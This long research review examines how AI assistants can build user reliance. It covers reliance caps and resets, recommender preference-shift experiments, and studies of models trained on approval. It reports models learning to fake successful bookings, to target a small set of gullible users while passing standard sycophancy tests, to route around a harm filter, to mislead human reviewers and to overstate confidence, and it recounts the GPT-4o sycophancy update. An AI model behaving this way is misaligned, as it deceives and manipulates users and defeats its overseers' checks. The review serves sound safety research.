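Oberman compares safeguards by how much of what the user originally valued the user can still secure, whatever the assistant says. The loss since launch has two parts. Past steering may have left the user in a worse situation, and present reliance lowers what they can guarantee from there. Oberman then subtracts a credit from this loss if the assistant actually helps. The user loses nothing in practice if the assistant always recommends what they would have chosen anyway, but at a reliance of 0.47 they still could not fully resist if the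 recommendations changed.

The launch check requires that reliance be low at the start and that no message shift the user's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. The second condition always holds, because a user who follows the assistant with probability ε cannot be shifted by more than ε. The check therefore detects nothing while reliance climbs from 0 to 0.47. Oberman proves that the only bound on the loss that depends solely on the starting level and holds for every γ is the trivial one, that the user may lose everything. In the example, reliance passes 0.9 for any γ above about 0.990.

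This result arises partly because the check's limit rises along with reliance. A team that kept measuring reliance against a fixed limit would notice the climb. Inspecting messages one by one is less reliable, even against a fixed limit, because a flattering message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the user was already going to do and so changes nothing in that round.

A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level, ε̄, whatever happens in the conversation. This limits the user's loss from present reliance to ε̄/(1 − γ)², where the largest possible loss is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, a 2 per cent cap guarantees a loss of no more than 8 out of 20. This is the worst case over all situations, and in the hard-task example the actual loss would be 0.4. At the same γ, the limit for a cap above 5 per cent is more than 20, so it gives no information.

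The assistant still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. With a cap of 20 per cent, the assistant in the example gains by sending 22 cultivating messages, which take reliance to just under the cap.

A periodic reset instead removes an approval-maximising assistant's incentive to build reliance, if it comes early enough that the later gain in approval can't make up for what the assistant gives up to build it. But the reset does not limit how high reliance can go within a session. If the strongest message has strength 0.1 and reliance starts at zero, reliance can reach 77 per cent by the last of 15 rounds. An assistant may send such messages for reasons unrelated to later approval, such as training data full of flattery. A cap would limit their effect during the session, while a reset would only end it when the session ends. A team that wants both to remove the incentive and to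 limit reliance within a session therefore needs both safeguards, even though a cap also limits good influence and a reset erases memory that makes an assistant useful.

Neither is easy to build. Clearing an assistant's memory does not clear the user's habits, but Oberman's result on incentives assumes that reliance returns to zero. A cap has to come from outside the relationship, and the people who run it may themselves rely on assistants. The closest legal equivalent is a limit on use. China's regulations of July 2026 require companion services to limit excessive use, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*. They do not cover workplace assistants, and someone who uses an assistant for only ten minutes a day may still follow everything it recommends.

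### Why neither undoes past steering

Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and a bad state. The user starts in the good state and would stay there if left alone. The assistant always sends a message that leads to the bad state, and nothing leads back. Deleting the only copy of an archive is an example.

Suppose a cap holds reliance at 1 per cent. The chance that the user is still in the good state after t rounds is 0.99 to the power t, which falls to one half after 69 rounds and to about 5 per cent after 300. Lowering reliance to zero at that point would stop further steering but not bring the archive back. Resets also fail if the assistant can rebuild some reliance in every session, because each session brings another chance of the irreversible step.

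The paper also proves that a cap does bound the loss as seen from launch, provided the user otherwise follows their own best plan. In this example, at γ = 0.95, that loss is 3.2 out of 20. It is modest because most of the damage comes late, when it is heavily discounted. Measured from round 300 instead, the user loses almost everything. A designer who relies on the 3.2 figure should be sure that the user would discount later rounds as steeply as the calculation does. For irreversible actions, limiting the actions themselves seems safer than limiting reliance.

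### How much rests on the assumptions

Oberman assumes that reliance raises approval and does not derive or measure α. If α is zero, cultivating reliance is never worthwhile. Halving α to 0.5 raises the patience threshold to 0.952, the same effect as 5 per cent decay. Some evidence supports the assumption that reliance raises approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found above-baseline thumbs-up rates in Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, though these observational data cannot show that reliance caused the approval.

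Cultivation may instead sacrifice less immediate approval than assumed, or none. Users often like flattery at once, as they seemed to in the test of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. If a cultivating message earns at least as much immediate approval as a plain answer, cultivation is worthwhile whenever there is a later round. If it earns strictly more, cultivation is worthwhile even in a single round, so shortening sessions would not remove the incentive.

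A further weakness is that the user in the model follows bad directions as readily as good ones and never becomes suspicious. This suits a worst-case guarantee but describes most people poorly. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) simulates a user whose engagement rises when advice prevents a mistake and falls when it is redundant. The assistant is rewarded when the user is correct, and its best policy is to stay silent in familiar situations so that the user still listens in unfamiliar ones. Over 100 steps, this policy led to 91 per cent correct decisions, against 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with none. The advice in the simulation is always right, and Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on people. Still, the simulation shows that planning around a user's future reliance can help the user when the reward is the user's success.

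Learning from experience does not fully protect a user either. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee for each task a user delegates, whether or not the task succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence. The user starts with beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing the report and, if they delegated, the result. In the paper's two-round game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could overstate its confidence without harming its reputation.

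Patience can have the opposite effect here from the one in Oberman's model. A patient agent avoids some bluffs when a single failure could destroy the user's trust. But when its reputation would survive a failure, its best strategy is to overstate its confidence on every hard task, however patient it is. Users' learning therefore restrains an agent with a good reputation less than one they are still unsure of.

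Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68 per cent of the gains that delegating to an honest agent would have brought. Of that loss, 71 per cent was unrecoverable even for a user who knew exactly how the agent reported, because the reports no longer contained the information needed. The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule, so the figures do not measure how quickly real people notice that the reports are unreliable.

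Oberman also leaves out people who use advice without following it. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Such a person can guarantee at least as good an outcome as the user in the model can, so the paper's upper limits on the loss still hold but may overstate the loss.

The model's other omission is skill loss. It compares the user with an unassisted self whose skills never decline, which makes things look better than they are. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays when they delegate, and who delegates more whenever the AI performs better than they do. No one in this model gains by making the person dependent, yet it still has two stable outcomes, one with high skill and no delegation and the other with full delegation and no skill left. With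 the paper's default values, a person exactly as skilled as the AI ends up with high skill if they begin by delegating 30 per cent of their tasks, and with none if they begin at 40 per cent. A more capable AI makes full delegation more likely, because delegation looks better for longer.

A reset lowers reliance but does not restore skill, and keeping sessions short may not prevent the loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found, in experiments with 1,222 participants, that after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, people performed worse and gave up more readily once the AI was gone. The experiments measured only immediate effects, so they cannot show how large the loss becomes over months.

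### An extension: when reliance also brings permission to act

The assistant in Oberman's model never acts on its own. Many products let their assistants do so, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving an agent more permission to act alone as its reputation grows. The following calculations extend Oberman's model to this case and are not results from Oberman's paper.

If permission grows in proportion to reliance, and full permission adds β to the reward in each round, perhaps because the assistant completes more tasks, then the reward becomes q(m) + (α + β)ε, and α + β replaces α in every formula. With β = 1 and no decay, the patience threshold falls from 0.909 to 0.833. At γ = 0.95, the stopping level rises from 0.47 to 0.74, and the longest session without an incentive to cultivate reliance falls from 15 rounds to 6. With 5 per cent decay, the threshold is 0.870, so decay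 at that rate no longer makes cultivation unprofitable at γ = 0.95.

A promotion at a fixed threshold, by contrast, can make a series of cultivating messages worthwhile even when none would be individually. Suppose that, in the 15-round sessions in which cultivation was not worthwhile, the user's acceptance rate reaches the threshold once reliance reaches 10 per cent. Eleven cultivating messages are then enough. Together they reduce discounted approval by about 0.27, after counting the extra approval they bring within the session. If the assistant keeps the permission after the reset removes the reliance, the permission makes up for that loss as long as it is worth more than about 0.023 per round.

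Letting the assistant act without asking also weakens a cap on reliance. If the assistant carries out 20 per cent of actions without asking, and the user follows its advice on 10 per cent of the rest, it determines 28 per cent of what happens (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the cap counts only advice, the measured reliance is 10 per cent. To give the protection that Oberman proves for an adviser, the cap would have to cover both the actions taken without asking and the advice followed, as a combined share.

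A permission stored in a settings file remains even if the user's reliance fades after a few bad weeks or a holiday. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that authority should be reversible and should continue only while current evidence justifies it. In the extended model, a permission that lapses with each reset has value only for the rest of the session. Four rounds would then remain after the eleven messages, and the permission would have to be worth about 0.13 per round, instead of 0.023, to offset the loss from sending them.

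## Judging how far users can be moved: evidence from recommender systems

The coin example and Oberman's model both assume a value for how strongly an assistant influences its user. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, are the best place to look for a measured value. Companies have optimised them for clicks and watch time for years, training them on clicks that depend partly on what the system showed. Their users have therefore lived with something like an acceptance loop for much longer than anyone has used an AI assistant.

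A recommender might change what people click, what they say they want, or what they believe. Evidence that it changed one of these is often weak evidence that it changed the others. People click on different things when they are shown different options, even if they want the same things as before. Clicks alone therefore cannot establish a preference shift, which is a change in what users want or tolerate that the system causes.

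### What simulations assume about users

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. Each item's score is how good it looks to the user multiplied by a weight for its place in the list, and in each round every user picks the item with the highest score. The weight of place n is n^−0.8, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than 6.3 times as good.

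The simulation compares four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system based on everyone's true tastes. It measures how alike users become by taking pairs of similar users and dividing the number of items both have consumed by the number either has consumed. If the developers train the recommender once, this overlap rises slightly above the ideal level and then falls back. If they retrain it every round, the overlap keeps growing but users get no more value. Users who lose value also tend to be those whose behaviour has become most like that of similar users.

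Users' tastes are fixed in the model, so none of this is a preference shift. Their behaviour narrows because they favour items near the top of the list and the developers then train on those choices. The same thing could happen in an acceptance log. If a code assistant lists short completions first and programmers take them because they come first, the log will appear to show a growing preference for short completions, even though no programmer's preferences have changed.

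In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) also let users' interests change. They separate the system's narrow selection of content from the drift in the user's own interests, and identify sufficient conditions for the process to degenerate over time. Results of this kind depend heavily on how users are assumed to react to a click. Suppose, as a toy example, that someone clicks on 60 per cent of the videos they see about a topic. If each click raises that chance by one percentage point and each ignored video lowers it by one, the chance climbs to about 77 per cent on average after 50 videos and keeps rising. If the recommender does exactly the same thing but people get bored, so that a click lowers the chance by one point and an ignored video raises it by one, the average falls to about 54 per cent after 50 videos and settles near one half.

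*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) assumes attraction, in which people come to like more of what they consume, so the system amplifies the preferences it serves. Under this assumption, adding a penalty for harmful content may not change the best recommendation policy unless developers also account for how preferences change. This warning against relying on a simple penalty to repair a loop applies only to users who respond in this way.

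*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) tested whether an algorithm would find such an effect without anyone pointing it out. It used Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings in the long run. The simulated users had content preferences that recommendations could change, and the algorithm learned to change them. That an ordinary learning method did this supports the argument from incentives. But the researchers built the simulated users to be changeable, so the simulation cannot show how much recommendations can change real people's preferences.

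### Estimating a shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate, before release, how a new recommender will affect its users, using existing logs.

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and passes them through an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Training adjusts the estimates until they predict the real choices well.
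2. Let the new recommender pick items for a simulated user, use the model to simulate the choice, add that choice to the user's history, and repeat. The result is a forecast of how preferences would change under a system that nobody has used yet.
3. Compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes that the team is willing to trust. The paper uses two. One is no change from the starting preferences, and the other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

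The comparison estimates how engaging users would have found the items they chose if their preferences had followed the safe path instead. A large drop in engagement is a reason to investigate. The team can also add the two safe-path scores to the training objective to penalise the recommender for moving people away from those paths.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximises engagement at each step, with one that maximises it over the whole interaction.

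| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under starting preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender gets 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. With their starting preferences, the same users would have got nothing from the items they ended up choosing. The penalty largely prevents this shift, but it also reduces engagement by 30 per cent, to below the level of the unpenalised myopic system. That is a larger drop than the paper's description of "slightly lower engagement" suggests.

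Much of the shift follows from the set-up. The simulated users adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they choose more predictably with some preferences than with others, so the recommender benefits from moving them towards those preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on this incentive. The more informative test is whether a model that sees only past menus and choices can anticipate the shift. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But when Carroll and colleagues also trained the recommenders inside the learned model, it estimated the unpenalised system's total score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was close, at 15.15 against a true score of 15.52.

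A team should therefore use this method to rank candidate versions, but should not treat a reassuring estimate as proof of safety, since the model's estimate for the worst system in this test was too optimistic. The method also needs a different baseline for an assistant, because random code suggestions, unlike random videos, would be useless. Programmers who work without the assistant might be a better comparison. The penalty also discourages good changes as well as bad ones, because a programmer who learns to value tests has moved away from their starting preferences too.

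### Field experiments: clicks follow the menu

The first large experiments on real feeds mostly found no change in users' attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a related experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) substantially reduced how much content users saw from politically like-minded sources. These users also saw less uncivil content and less from sources that repeatedly post misinformation,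 but their attitudes did not change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists further null results from experiments that limited reshared posts or removed political advertising.

Later experiments on other platforms had more mixed results. In the table, "sd" means standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.12 sd would move a person from the middle of the group past about 5 per cent of the others.

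| Experiment | People analysed | Exposure | Behaviour | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of YouTube, slanted or balanced recommendations | 6,044 in three studies | One session, 23 minutes on average | More videos from the favoured side | Mostly no detectable change |
| X, hostile political posts moved down | 727 | 7 days | No detectable change | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| X, hostile political posts moved up | 529 | 7 days | No detectable change | 2.5 degrees colder |
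| X, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Engagement up 0.14 sd | 0.12 sd more conservative on policy and news |
| X, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant change | No detectable change |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, five new rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Polarisation down 0.027 sd |

For the YouTube experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a starting video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, compared with two in the balanced version.

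The slanted version raised the share of videos from the viewer's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. If viewers had picked at random, the share would have risen by about 12 points because more such videos were on offer. The change in what was offered can therefore explain the whole change in viewing, without any change in viewers' tastes.

Opinions on the two issues hardly moved. The studies were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, both towards the conservative position. In a fourth study, 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.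 Rising extremity had no detectable effect. But moderates who watched conservative videos ended up slightly more conservative than those who watched liberal ones, so the surveys could detect persuasion when it occurred.

This is good evidence against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly change most people's opinions. It provides little evidence about the effects of months of use or about small groups who are unusually easy to influence, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

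### Opinions that move without the clicks

One experiment on X found the reverse. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange participants' feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. The extension then either moved down the posts that showed at least four of the eight, or inserted more of them.

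After three days of ordinary use and seven of altered feeds, participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostile content rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals that run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how often people visited, reposted or liked, and 74 per cent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

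A team that watched only its engagement logs would have missed this change. But the null result on engagement is not very precise. The group that saw more hostile content had a repost rate of 1.07 per cent, against 0.52 per cent in its control group, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023 they paid users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of participants used the chronological feed before the experiment. Switching the algorithm on for these people made their views more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Of those switched, 25 per cent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those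 who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these views among people who were used to it. The likely reason is that the algorithm had also changed which accounts people followed. Among participants who newly switched it on, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account at the end of the experiment, against 8.0 per cent in the comparison group. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so it keeps showing posts from accounts the user followed because of the algorithm. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

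This could explain Meta's null results, because those experiments also took the algorithm away from people who had already used it. But the asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differ in ways the survey did not capture, such as a stronger wish for control, and react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained.

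An assistant's equivalent of the list of followed accounts might be saved instructions, project templates or a habit of approving without reading. If a team switches off an experienced user's assistant for a month and sees no change, the assistant may have already changed the user before the test began.

### Longer exposure

The effects in these experiments don't keep accumulating at the same rate. If hostile content moved people by 2.1 degrees every week, removing it for six months would warm them by more than 50 degrees. Stray and colleagues altered feeds for about that long and found a much smaller change. Between September 2024 and February 2025, their browser extension applied one of five new rankings to the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankings promoted posts that might appeal across party lines, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Another ranking added news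 from politically varied sources.

Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. The interventions differ too much for a direct comparison with Piccardi and colleagues, but the results don't support multiplying a week's effect by the number of weeks to estimate a longer-term effect. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so they believe they measured roughly where people settle.

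Of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, three showed a statistically significant change: polarisation, time on the platforms and users' reported experiences. They found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. With ten tests, one result at the 5 per cent level could be due to chance, but the estimates for all five rankings showed less polarisation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The experiment couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so it may understate what a platform could do.

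### What people say they want

What users engage with can differ from what they say they want, even before the users themselves have changed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They then asked each user whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these.

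Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the algorithmic timeline. Yet Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected, which were more hostile to the opposing side and left readers feeling worse about that side. When the researchers rebuilt the timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most, it was less angry and less partisan, though it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's existing views. The study compared timelines and did not measure what people wanted before and after using the algorithm. It therefore shows that what users click on differs from what they say they want, but not whether the algorithm changed either.

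In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings increased the time people spent on X by about 19 seconds a day. Across the three platforms, polarisation fell but people reported slightly worse experiences. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 sd but worsened reported experiences by 0.068 sd. Whether a designer judged the new rankings better or worse for users would therefore have depended on whether they measured only time on X or asked only about users' experiences.

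Pressing "accept" on a proposal is much closer to a click than to an answer about what someone wants on reflection.

### From political opinions to habits of work

The field experiments show that changing the ranking can shift behaviour immediately and sometimes shift attitudes slightly. Each experiment also gives a lower bound on the platform's performative power over the participants. But none separates the effect of the content from any effect the algorithm has learned to produce, so we can't tell from them whether real recommenders learn to shape their users as the simulated ones do.

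They also measured political attitudes, which are hard to change. Liu and colleagues suggest that opinions on less prominent issues may be easier to move, and few people hold views on unit tests as firmly as views on gun control. But programmers get feedback when their code breaks, which people watching political videos don't get. My guess is that preferences about style and thoroughness would move more than the political results suggest, and beliefs about whether code works would move less, at least where failures show up quickly. A team with a product can measure this for its own users.

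### Measuring the shift in one product

The most direct method is a randomised holdout, in which the team withholds a feature from randomly chosen users for the whole test. For an assistant that learns from acceptance, the useful comparison is between users of a version that developers keep retraining on acceptances and users of a version they train in the same way but without acceptances. A third group with no assistant would show the effect of having one at all. The results from X suggest recruiting people who have never used the product, because it has already changed experienced users, whichever group they join. Where colleagues share code and habits, the team should assign each workgroup to a single test group, or the test groups will influence each other.

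The test needs to run longer than a normal A/B test. Three months is a reasonable minimum if users adjust as slowly as they seem to on social media, and the team should measure the effect several times to see whether it is still growing.

The team can separate the effect of better outputs from the effect of changed users by asking both groups to judge the same set of proposals at the end. Suppose users of the retrained assistant accept 95 per cent of its proposals, and the comparison group accepts 90 per cent of theirs. If the two groups then accept 93 and 90 per cent of the shared set, about 3 points of the 5-point difference come from a change in the users. That change is not necessarily harmful, since the users may have learned something.

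The team should also measure preferences outside the product, before and after the test. It could survey programmers on how much they value tests or how carefully they want to review changes, and observe what they do in a short exercise without the assistant. Where the question appears can affect the answer. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw less hostile content reported less anger when asked in the feed, but not when surveyed after the experiment. The in-feed answers seem to have reflected a passing mood, and ratings given beside an assistant's output may do the same.

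Detecting small shifts requires large groups. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 sd, a team needs about 1,100 people in each group, and for 0.03 sd it needs about 17,400. Measuring people's answers before the test reduces the latter to about 6,300 per group if those answers correlate at 0.8 with their later ones. A team that finds no shift should report the smallest shift it could have detected, because a null result from 200 users is compatible with a larger effect than any in the table.

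Finally, the team has to track users who leave. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension and 9,386 met the conditions for analysis, but the last survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that the new rankings had changed who dropped out, but a product can easily lose its most critical users first. Suppose half of an assistant's users accept 95 per cent of proposals and the other half accept 85 per cent, for an average of 90. If half of the stricter group then stops using the assistant, the average rises to nearly 92 per cent, although the remaining users accept proposals at the same rates as before and the proposals are no better.

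## What assistants trained on user approval have learned to do

The experiments on social media feeds could not show whether an algorithm had learned to shape its users. Researchers can test this more directly with language models by comparing a model's answers before and after training it on approval. Much of this work concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify. Some models trained on approval also learned to give users false information.

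The evidence has to support three separate claims. An incentive exists if people approve of a harmful behaviour more than a better alternative. A model has learned the behaviour if the behaviour becomes more common after training on approval. Users are harmed if they end up with false beliefs or make choices they would regret. Most of the studies support only one or two of these claims.

### What simulated ratings taught a model

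In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. A language model played the users and gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely without needing pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training until the ratings stopped improving.

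| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Report failed bookings as successful, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a first risky step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
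| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The researchers decided what the simulated users would like, so they built the incentive into the experiment and tested whether the model would learn to exploit it. It did so within a few rounds, even though it was never told to mislead anyone and could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its own answers. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

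In the booking conversations, users could not see that the tool had failed, so they rated false confirmations highly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses "strategic deception" for misleading output that depends on rewards or instructions, and leaves open whether the system has intentions. The false confirmations fit this definition because they became common once training rewarded them.

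Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges. When they allowed up to ten, they saw no significant further increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. Their results therefore concern approval that a model can win immediately, and are not evidence that a model will learn to build acceptance slowly, as in Oberman's calculations.

### When only 2 per cent of users can be swayed

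Most people would not approve of a chatbot encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a mix of users in which only a small minority would. Background at the start of each conversation hinted that these swayable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made up their own minds. When 2 per cent of users were swayable, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. The result also held when the background did not describe the swayable users as gullible.

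A model that encouraged everyone would gain approval from 2 users in 100 and lose it from the other 98. It can win approval from both groups by treating them differently.

The behaviour is also hard to find when only 2 per cent of users are swayable. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of those users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that had learned to target them scored no worse than it had before training.

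The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed misleading users for their own benefit. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence of intent.

### Filtering out the harmful examples

If a user gives a thumbs-up to harmful advice, a developer can leave that conversation out of the training data. Williams and colleagues tried this, using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge what was harmful. The filter often reduced the harmful behaviour but did not reliably remove it. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from learning to report false bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New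 York in such weather. The filter missed this because a single such remark looks harmless.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

Adding examples from standard safety datasets worked less well, doing little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a team that relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

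### Real reviewers approve more wrong answers

No real person rated anything in those experiments, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

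The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They built two rewards for answering questions, one from people's judgements of similar answers and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. Reviewers they had watched beforehand typically wrote two or three simple tests to check a program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

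Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students judged answers to 250 questions per task, and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
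|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, reviewers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The reviewers took at least as much care with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The faults were harder to find because the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, and some passed every test the reviewer wrote. Its wrong answers to questions about passages were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence.

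An acceptance rate can also rise in this way without better work. If the reviewer of the coding assistant with 900 sound and 100 faulty proposals accepted all the sound ones and caught faults as often as these students did, the reviewer would accept about 30 of the faulty proposals before the assistant's training and about 48 after it. The acceptance rate would rise from 93 per cent to 94.8 per cent, just short of the 95 per cent bar for promotion. The programming problems in the study were difficult, and reviewers of routine changes might do better, but few people who approve proposals all day can spend ten minutes on each.

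Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for correct answers. The model answered correctly more often, and its wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between approval and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a released product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several reward signals, along with others for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

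Before the release, OpenAI's tests of ability and behaviour generally showed good results. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company also ran an A/B test comparing thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This test was not an independent check on the new reward, because it relied partly on the same ratings. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups through flattery would do well on both the reward and the A/B test.

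Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began the withdrawal the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

How much the thumbs-up signal contributed is uncertain. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's longer account added that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings. The episode is therefore strong evidence that user approval can lead a company to release a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that training on approval made this model sycophantic.

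OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which by Oberman's calculation could strengthen the incentive to build reliance.

### Do people prefer flattery?

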